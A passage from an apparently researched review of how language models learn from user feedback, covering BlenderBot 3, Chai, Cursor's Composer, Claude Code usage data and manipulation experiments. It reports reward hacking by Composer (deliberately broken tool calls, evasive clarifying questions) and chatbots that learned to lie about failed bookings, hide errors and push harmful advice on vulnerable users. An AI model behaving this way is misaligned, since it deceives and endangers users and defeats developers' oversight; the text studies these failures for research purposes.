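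Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that a model that can't fix an error unaided also has trouble recognising the fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on errors it could fix by itself and 72% of the time on errors it had needed the complaint to fix. They also found that revisions made without a complaint contained more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favour. Consistent with this, the judge preferred the correct answer more than 96% of the time when the planted error was the only difference between two answers.

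The results on real complaints are harder to interpret because nobody knew the right answer. A revision succeeded if it addressed the complaint, which gave an obvious advantage to a model that had read it. The judge in the comparison test, however, did not see the complaint. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then for larger text. One revision enlarges the text and another improves the colours. Only the first addresses the complaint, but a judge who knows only that somebody asked for a chart could reasonably prefer the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that seemed to be matters of taste, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

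The check also agreed poorly with human labels on 63 real cases, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is fairly high, if most labels are the same. If the model and the person each marked 85% of revisions as successful, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 81% of them, though chance alone would produce about 75%. Random mistakes by the checker would shrink the gap between 70% and 89% rather than create it. But a checker that gave credit for visibly following the complaint would widen the gap, and there are too few human labels to show how much of it is real.

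Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models, though they expect their findings to apply to training. Their explanation fits Liu and colleagues' comparison of rewritten answers better than it fits the losses on WildBench. The WildBench judge graded answers to new requests, so it had no particular complaint to overlook, although a preference for polished style could still have affected the scores.

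If LLM judges do miss real corrections, RLHI's filter has the same weakness. It would discard revisions that fix problems the reward model can't detect, and those may be the most useful for training. Human judges aren't an easy replacement, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people struggled to compare long technical answers. Tests with checkable answers avoid the problem. On such tests, Qwen3-8B made a small gain on IFEval from real replies, and RLHI produced a larger gain in reasoning from simulated ones.

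### Separating corrections from preferences

Some of the noise comes from treating every reply as if it applied to all users. SLIFT, a method designed by Li and colleagues, first splits each reply into separate remarks and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A remark is a "Fix" if no response could fully satisfy the request without following it. It is a "Spec" if only some acceptable responses follow it. Remarks that are vague, conflict with the request or start a new task are "Null".

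For example, a user asks for a chart of 2025 sales, gets one with 2024 figures, and replies, "That's the 2024 data. Make the bars blue, and write an email to my boss." The remark about the data is a Fix, the request for blue bars is a Spec, and the request for an email is Null.

SLIFT leaves the original model unchanged and trains two small sets of additional weights, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from the Fixes by self-distillation, which changes the model's default behavior. An additional training term keeps its predictions close to those the model would have made without feedback. The Specialist learns from the Specs. It reads a new request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change. Null remarks have no effect.

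Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the remarks in real logs as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null. Training on whole replies lets all three kinds influence the model's default behaviour.

On the benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. With 15,000 examples of real feedback, it raised Ministral 3 14B's score on IFEval from about 66% to 70% and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from about 64% to 66%. Sending both Fixes and Specs to the Generalist lost roughly half of the IFEval gain and most of the AlpacaEval gain. Training the Specialist without examples of answers it should leave alone caused the largest loss. The IFEval score fell to 58%, well below the model's starting score, probably because the Specialist kept making changes that broke the user's instructions.

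The simulated and real feedback also differed in quality. Li and colleagues used another model to check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and clear about what to change. By this measure, 97% of the simulated feedback was fully usable, but only 50% of the real feedback was. The gap barely changed when they matched the two sets by kind of task. Results from simulated complaints, including RLHI's gain in reasoning and the planted-error tests, may therefore overstate what a developer would get from real logs.

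SLIFT doesn't solve the problem of mistaken users. The model sorts the remarks itself, so it could accept a false correction and label it a Fix. The Specialist also can't identify who is asking. It learns which refinements people tend to want for a certain kind of request, so someone who hates blue could still get blue bars.

### Adapting to one user without retraining

A model can learn one person's tastes quickly if it trains on that person's replies alone. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons. When they reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. But the judge in this test was instructed to ignore factual correctness. A company would also have to keep separate weights for each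 customer.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, adapt a model to a user without changing its weights. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. UPSHIFT records the average hidden state of the model's response before and after the user's feedback, and averages the difference over many conversations:

v = average of (state after feedback − state before feedback)

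When the user asks something new, the system adds α · v to the hidden states while the model writes its answer, where α sets the adjustment's strength. Averaging is meant to cancel out changes caused by the topic and keep the user's recurring preferences. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, and feedback shifted it by (2, 3) in one conversation and (2, −3) in another, the average would be (2, 0), which keeps the part that both conversations share.

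Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. Another language model read each user's profile and judged answers on new topics. With the best settings, Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses, rose from 1364 to 1605. That gap corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

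Much of this improvement may have had little to do with the individual user. In a check on five users, a user's own v beat other users' by 32 to 105 Elo points, depending on the model and settings, which means winning about 55% to 65% of comparisons. The rest of the improvement could come from changes that most users ask for, such as more detail. The profiles also contained work histories rather than preferences about answers, so a language model had to guess what the simulated users would like.

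A company can store v compactly, delete it easily, and leave the user's old conversations out of the prompt. But the user can't read a list of numbers and correct a mistaken belief in it, as they could with a written memory. One v also can't represent a preference that depends on the situation, such as wanting short answers at work and long ones at home. Wang and colleagues warn that users may prefer sycophancy or unjustified confidence, in which case UPSHIFT would give them more of either.

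## Products that learn from their users while in service

Researchers in the training studies mostly worked with old logs of people talking to other models. A company with its own chatbot can train on reactions to the current version, release the result and see how people react to that. It can also run an A/B test, in which it gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. The people in these tests are using the product for their own purposes, and there can be enough of them to detect effects too small for most experiments. But companies choose what to measure and what to publish.

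### BlenderBot 3 and its public

In August 2022, Meta put *BlenderBot 3*, a chatbot for general conversation, on a public website for adults in the United States. It later released the conversations of users who had agreed to share them. When a user gave a thumbs-down and picked a reason, the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, which the user could answer in their own words. Meta planned to retrain the model on large batches of this material rather than after each conversation.

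To find out which kinds of feedback were worth collecting, Meta's researchers had crowdworkers talk to two older chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Both search the internet before they respond, so the crowdworkers could also point out which step had failed and correct it, for example by writing a better search query. The table shows how many responses people rated as good after the chatbots were trained on each kind of feedback.

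| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Thumbs up or down | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| A better final response | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| A correction to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Thumbs and corrected steps together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Free text helped least, although it can contain far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The training method explains some of this result. The figures for thumbs ratings come from the better of two methods, and with the other method, thumbs ratings helped BlenderBot 2 slightly less than free text did. Language models have also become much better at interpreting comments since 2022.

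*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how the public used the chatbot and how Meta trained its successor, BlenderBot 3x. The researchers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the reasons users chose from a menu, but not their free-text comments. The full collection has more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

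Many users were hostile or tried to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary. These conversations contained about 30% of users' messages. Crowdworkers judged 45.5% of the user messages in them to be good, compared with 75.4% in the others. The share of hostile users depends on how people hear about a product. A small test before the launch, with users recruited through an advertisement, had far fewer adversarial conversations. After the launch and the news coverage that came with it, many users wanted to talk about divisive politics or Meta's chief executive.

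Crowdworkers also checked the users' ratings. They considered 17.5% of the unrated messages bad, compared with about 10% of the liked messages and 51% of the disliked ones. So a dislike was much stronger evidence than a like. But crowdworkers disagreed with nearly half of the dislikes, more than twice the share in the earlier check on the smaller BlenderBot 3 model. Ratings from adversarial conversations were only a little less reliable than the rest, which suggests that many people who were rude to the chatbot still rated it honestly.

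### Finding the unreliable users

A single odd rating may be an honest mistake, so to find bad feedback, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, consider everything else a user has contributed as well as the individual message. They call users who give careless or malicious feedback trolls, and the others helpers.

Their method divides the labelled messages into several parts. It trains a model on all but one part, uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this until it has a prediction for every message. A user whose labels often disagree with the predictions is probably unreliable. One version of the method scores each message x as

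score(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · g

where f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.75. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, training would keep the label from the first user and discard the same label from the second.

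Ju and colleagues tested several methods on a small task, in which a classifier learned from 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the simulated users were trolls. The table gives the classifier's error rate on clean data.

| Method | Helpers only | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who label everything safe | Trolls who send only disguised abuse, labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
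| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Remove every wrong label | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both worked best against most trolls. Removing only users was less effective because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave. None of the filters helped against trolls who sent abuse without obvious bad words and labelled it safe, and the three in the table made the classifier worse. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of that kind of abuse, so the model had nothing to compare the false labels with.

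Filtering also discards a lot of good data. Against trolls who reversed labels, removing both caught 83% of the wrong labels, but 46% of what it removed was correct. The method treats disagreement with the model as a sign of a bad user, so it could remove an expert who is right about something most users get wrong.

Ju and colleagues again found low-quality messages in real BlenderBot 3 conversations more accurately when they considered the user's other messages. But they checked only 527 messages, and they tested whether the messages were good, not whether users' ratings were honest.

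### What the training gained

Users had rated only about 4% of the chatbot's messages, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to label the rest. In tests on a small version of the chatbot, 83.3% of responses scored as good before any of this training. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share to 85.1%, and using a reward model trained on those ratings to label all the messages raised it to 89.5%. Training the chatbot to imitate what users wrote lowered the share from 83.3% to 79.0%.

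Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of responses from the full-size BlenderBot 3x as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3 at the same size. Members of the public also liked more of its messages (3.47% compared with 2.12%) and disliked slightly fewer (1.40% compared with 1.63%).

Much of the credit may belong to paid crowdworkers, because the final reward model also learned from about 23,000 of their judgements. A reward model trained on those alone could tell good messages from bad with 88.8% accuracy. One trained only on the public's 94,000 ratings reached 80.7%, or 82.0% after Xu and colleagues had removed unreliable users. Adding the public's ratings to the crowdworkers' judgements raised accuracy only from 88.8% to 89.2%, though the test favoured the crowdworkers because crowdworkers had also supplied its correct answers.

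Training the chatbot to give better responses didn't make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, the small version gave safe responses 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% after it. Xu and colleagues raised the safe response rate to over 99% by adding examples of when to avoid a topic and when not to.

### Rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. Its users rarely need a correct answer, so the company looked for signs of enjoyment. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on what users did after each response. One model predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would press a button to get a different response, and a third whether the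 user would keep talking without pressing the button.

The chatbot's own weights didn't change. It wrote four possible responses to each message, and the app displayed the one with the highest predicted reward. Irvine and colleagues tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another response | Users still active on day 30 |
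|---|---|---|---|
| User goes on talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to 13%. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual starting rate. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the last two rows may not really differ. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. (The paper reads like a draft, with "X%" in places where a result should be.)

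Conversation length was a poor guide even to whether people came back. Choosing responses that users were unlikely to replace made conversations only slightly longer, but it increased retention about twice as much as choosing responses that kept people talking.

Neither measure shows whether users benefited. Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer and return more often because they enjoy the app. Some surely do, but people also return to things they wish they could stop using, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and considered choice. A month of data on app use doesn't cover users' sleep, work or friendships, and nobody asked the users whether they were glad they had spent the time.

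A reward model trained on whether people go on talking can also penalise a good ending. Suppose a user writes that they ought to go to bed. "Sleep well" would probably end the conversation, while a response that hints at a secret might prolong it, so the model would score the hint higher. Requests for another response are a better signal in this respect, because a user who is happy with "Sleep well" has no reason to make one.

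### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an agent that can change files and run commands in a programmer's project. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains Composer, one of the models behind this agent, on users' reactions.

Cursor's editor records what users do after the agent responds. Cursor converts these records into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs automatic tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse, and releases it if it passes. The cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

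This speed keeps the feedback relevant, because nearly all of it concerns the version in training or one only a few hours older. Jackson and colleagues add that each update needs a large batch of rewards because rewards from live use are noisy. They also say that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor doesn't publish its reward formula, but part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes. Cursor also reports an A/B test on Composer 1.5.

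| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

If a programmer asks for a sales chart and keeps the code, the first measure improves, but if they write "That broke the other charts", the second gets worse.

These improvements are small, assuming the percentages are relative. If one response in ten led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% reduction would prevent about three such messages per 1,000 responses. Detecting such a small change reliably takes roughly 150,000 responses from each version, which a popular product can collect quickly. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how certain the results are.

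Part of the fall in complaints may also come from faster responses rather than better code. On Chai's app, adding a one-second delay to the same responses shortened conversations by about 3%.

Both user measures also miss harm that takes time to appear. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security flaw might not be discovered for months, and until then the edit would count as a success because it was still in the codebase. A programmer who accepts code without reading it also produces the same record as one who has checked every line.

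### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Both were cases of reward hacking, and both arose because the reward left something out.

Composer issues tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, presumably because it seemed useless for training. Composer then began to produce invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

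Training encouraged broken calls even though they were missing from the data. This was probably because each failed attempt at a hard task made further attempts less likely, which made broken calls relatively more likely, and the data had no examples that would lower their probability. Suppose the model makes a valid attempt 99% of the time and a broken call 1% of the time. If training on failures halves the odds of a valid attempt ten times, the model will make broken calls about 91% of the time. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

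In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous.

Asking the user questions can be useful, but an agent can also learn to do it just to avoid a risky edit. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If the agent has a 40% chance of getting an edit right, editing has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking scores better. One question might raise the chance of a good edit to 90%, while another, such as "Shall I go ahead?", would leave it at 40% and waste the user's time. Both earn 0, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the useful one.

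A quirk in Cursor's actual reward, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe, meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. They report that the agent's editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward until the rate was stable, but they don't explain how they changed it. A stable editing rate doesn't show that the agent asks the right questions. Checking whether users' answers change what the agent does next would test this more directly.

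Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely to happen but also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempt therefore "essentially becomes a bug report". This is convincing for failures that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing, but less so for behaviour that users like at the time, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users really want, and the initial reward failed to do this in both of the paper's cases.

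Unwanted habits can also develop without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that, while training in simulated coding sessions, started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to do everything through the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them when needed. It also separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions, and questions that need an answer but no edits. Tests like these can catch an agent that asks too many or too few questions before users have to complain.

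### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in a sample of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A well-designed agent should ask more often on complex tasks, but these figures don't show that the questions were useful, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary.

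Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for both kinds of stop. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
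| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about half of the interruptions clearly involved a problem with Claude's work or a gap in what it knew, so interruptions are unreliable as a negative reward. A user who stops the agent because they already have enough help may be satisfied. A user who changes the requirements has learned something new about what they want, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

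Interruptions also depend on how people supervise the agent. New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. People who approve every action can stop a mistake before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt. A company that compared only the interruption rates might conclude that Claude works worse for experienced users, when those users have given it more freedom.

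Each user reply now follows many agent actions, which makes it harder to learn from. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. If the user then writes "That's wrong", it is unclear which of the ten actions was at fault. Jackson and colleagues expect the same trend to have a benefit, because users of longer-running agents will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

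The sessions also show that feedback from novices is likely to be missing. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. People who give up like this may leave no correction to learn from. More expert users give more precise instructions and are more likely to correct Claude, though this is partly true by definition, because Claude used those signs to rate expertise. An agent trained on replies could therefore improve fastest for the people who already do well with it.

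Whether a user confirms success can depend on the person. Anthropic counted explicit confirmation as one sign that a session had succeeded, along with passing tests and saved code. Managors had slightly higher success rates than software engineers by this measure, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. It could not check whether anyone later used the code.

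## Experiments with simulated users who can be manipulated

A company's records can show that an agent pleases its users, but not whether it does so by deceiving them. To study this without harming anyone, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on the ratings of simulated users who could be manipulated.

### How the training worked

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice. In each situation, the chatbot wrote one or two responses to a simulated user, played by another copy of Llama or, in one setting, by GPT-4o-mini.

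The simulated user rated each response from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues took the probability p(k) that the model gave to each rating k and calculated

score = Σ k · p(k)

If the model gave a 60% probability to a rating of 8, 30% to a 9 and 10% to a 3, the score would be 7.8. Out of every 160 conversations, the ten with the highest scores counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used on logged replies. They then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. Each round started from the previous one, so a slight tendency to indulge users could grow.

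### What the chatbot learned

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | Example after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | A chef who has given up heroin asks about taking some before a critic's visit. The chatbot calls it a great idea. |
| Booking | Good news, since they couldn't see that the booking system had failed | The system returns an error. The chatbot tells a couple that it has booked their anniversary dinner. |
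| Advice on actions | Encouragement, since the harmful action felt good at first | A transplant patient asks about skipping the medicine that prevents rejection. The chatbot suggests a break, then congratulates the patient for taking one. |
| Politics | Agreement | A user hints that political violence may be necessary. The chatbot agrees and praises Stalin. |

Before this training, the chatbot rarely did anything harmful except in some of the advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, problematic behaviour increased in all four settings within a few rounds. In follow-up tests of therapy conversations, the rate of harmful behaviour reached 100% for the most dangerous topics. The judge was inconsistent, counting encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when the user was visibly gullible.

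Williams and colleagues were surprised by how quickly this happened, because KTO can reinforce only what the chatbot writes, and safety training had made harmful responses rare. They got similar results with another training method and with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting a small minority

Because few people would approve of a therapist recommending heroin, Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into vulnerable ones, who rewarded validation, and others, who rewarded honest help. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, presented as its memory of them, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

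Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to act harmfully with them while treating everyone else much as it had before training. To illustrate this, the researchers gave it the same message from an independent and a gullible version of a man called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The chatbot offered to help the independent Mateo explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

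These profiles came close to labelling the vulnerable users, so Williams and colleagues also tried other clues in experiments where half of the users were vulnerable. In one version, the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people by colour even faster than by gullibility, possibly because its safety training made it more careful with someone described as gullible. When the only clues were subtle differences in the opening message, it had trouble distinguishing users at first, but not after a second exchange. When the opening messages were identical, it could rely only on what users wrote next, and it acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

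These follow-ups don't show that a chatbot could find a 2% minority from such weak clues. With the example scores in the theory section, manipulation raises the chatbot's expected score only if the chatbot is about 78% sure that a user is vulnerable. If half of users are vulnerable, a clue that is 3.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that level, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be about 170 times as common. A stored profile or months of conversation might provide evidence that strong, but one ambiguous message probably wouldn't.

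### Why ordinary tests missed it

Manipulating only 2% of users barely changes a model's average ratings, so Williams and colleagues checked whether publicly available safety tests would reveal the manipulation. Two of the tests measure sycophancy by how much a user's stated opinion changes the model's answers to quiz questions or its feedback on a piece of work. The third measures how often at least one of the model's 25 completions of an unfinished sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

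| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

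The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions contain no profile of a gullible user, so nothing in them would trigger the behaviour. The booking chatbot's scores didn't change, because neither kind of test checks whether a model lies about a failed booking. But the harmful behaviour carried over to some other situations. For example, the chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings, although it had never trained on them.

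Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. Only the company that trained the model can do this properly, because outsiders don't know which clues it has learned to respond to. More specific tests may also help, and *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

Asking the chatbot to explain itself was no more reliable. The researchers had a version trained with 10% vulnerable users write out its reasoning before each response. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. It had not written out its reasoning during training, so the training had changed its justifications without targeting them. A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reaches its response.

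### Remedies that made the behaviour subtler

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. In therapy conversations, the examples lowered sycophancy and toxicity scores well below the original chatbot's, which could lead a developer to believe they had worked.

One of the two safety collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, may have been a poor choice. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that agreement with the user's views is among the best predictors of which responses people preferred in that collection. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the other collection helped only slightly more, and adding HH-RLHF made the chatbot less sycophantic on the tests.

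Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried prompting it with a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they trained the chatbot against the vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the vetoes stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it found another way to avoid admitting errors. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and had wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the failure. GPT-4o-mini did not veto conversations like this, although its instructions warned that hiding errors from the user was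 deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these experiments, Carroll compares blocking manipulation to whack-a-mole, because the incentive to manipulate remains after each form is blocked.

Vetoes failed differently in therapy talk and politics. They removed most of the harmful conversations from the training data, but the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by learning from borderline cases. For example, a user who wants to gamble might rate "Please talk to someone first" 6 and "I can see why you're tempted" 8. A judge might reasonably allow both, but training on those scores still makes the chatbot more indulgent, and after several rounds it can become more indulgent than any response the judge approved.

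A questioner at the talk asked whether developers could identify vulnerable users and exclude them from training. Carroll had no firm answer, but thought the chatbot might already have learned which traits identify these users. Excluding them would also not help with bookings, where any user can be deceived because nobody sees the error.

### From ratings to replies

The simulated users gave scores, so these experiments are about ratings. Replies would create the same pressure only if the developer turned them into a reward, for example by scoring how satisfied they sound, and if manipulated users wrote more favourable replies than they would after an honest response. A couple falsely told they have a table might write "Wonderful, thank you!", while a couple told about the error might write "Can't you try again?", so a reward based on tone would favour the lie.

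The chatbot would also have to produce the manipulative response occasionally, and the developer would have to keep training on reactions to new versions, as Cursor already does every few hours with its coding agent. To target particular people, the chatbot would need clues about them, which it can get from a memory or a long conversation.

Unlike an immediate score, replies can reveal a lie later, because the couple can come back and write that the restaurant had no record of them. But this would discourage lying only if the developer connected the complaint to the earlier response, and many users would never return to complain.

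### Would real people reward this?

The simulated users may be easier to manipulate than people. Williams and colleagues instructed the vulnerable ones to reward validation, so the experiments show what training does when such users exist, but not how many real users would do the same. The researchers admit that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails and harmful actions that reliably feel good. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would, and that it would take only a small minority of real users giving such feedback.

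There is evidence that people reward milder forms of validation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 participants discussed interpersonal conflicts. They preferred sycophantic responses, and these responses increased their trust in the AI. The paper also found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. However, no model was trained on the participants' reactions, and siding with someone in an argument is far less extreme than recommending heroin.

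Williams and colleagues decided against training on real users because it would be expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite a study in which training on human judgements led models to convince people that wrong answers were right. They expect manipulation to be easier with users than with paid annotators, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

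The models were also small by 2026 standards. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, and a larger model would probably be better at recognising vulnerable users. But it might also have more robust safety training, and the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger. In early tests with conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm didn't increase much, so the results are weak evidence about slow manipulation over weeks.

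### Judging a response by its outcome

A developer can also change the reward by asking users to judge a response after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. If U is how good the outcome is for the user, the two kinds of rating estimate

immediate rating: E[U | what the user believes after the conversation]

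hindsight rating: E[U | what a separate simulation predicts]

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the user and an unsuitable one −1. A user who needs an 8K screen thinks a television has a 30% chance of having one, so buying it has an expected value of −0.4. If the chatbot falsely claims that the screen is 8K and the user becomes 90% sure, the expected value rises to 0.8, which improves the immediate rating. But if the simulation uses the television's true resolution, buying it is still worth −1, so the lie doesn't improve a rating given in hindsight.

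Liang and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the choices of a larger Llama model that played the user. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of users' decisions fell. With hindsight feedback, both rose. They then recruited 200 people online, gave each a shopping task and had them question one of two chatbots. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price, and an unsuitable one scored −1. Buying nothing scored 0.

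| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned items | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. This is good evidence that real people can be satisfied with misleading advice until they learn the result. But the conditions were simple: participants chose from a few set questions, read answers written in advance, and didn't spend their own money.

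According to Liang and colleagues, the simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot can't influence the simulation's mistakes. That condition would fail if the simulation took the conversation as input and treated the chatbot's claims as true. The condition is easier to meet in a shop, where a table lists every product's features, than in therapy, which has no such table.

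The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. A transplant patient who skips a dose on a chatbot's advice may feel better that evening and rate the advice highly, long before any damage appears. Even a much later judgement can mislead if the chatbot has changed what the person wants. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories in the theory section, would still approve of his conversion years later.

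## Case reports of learning from users that went wrong

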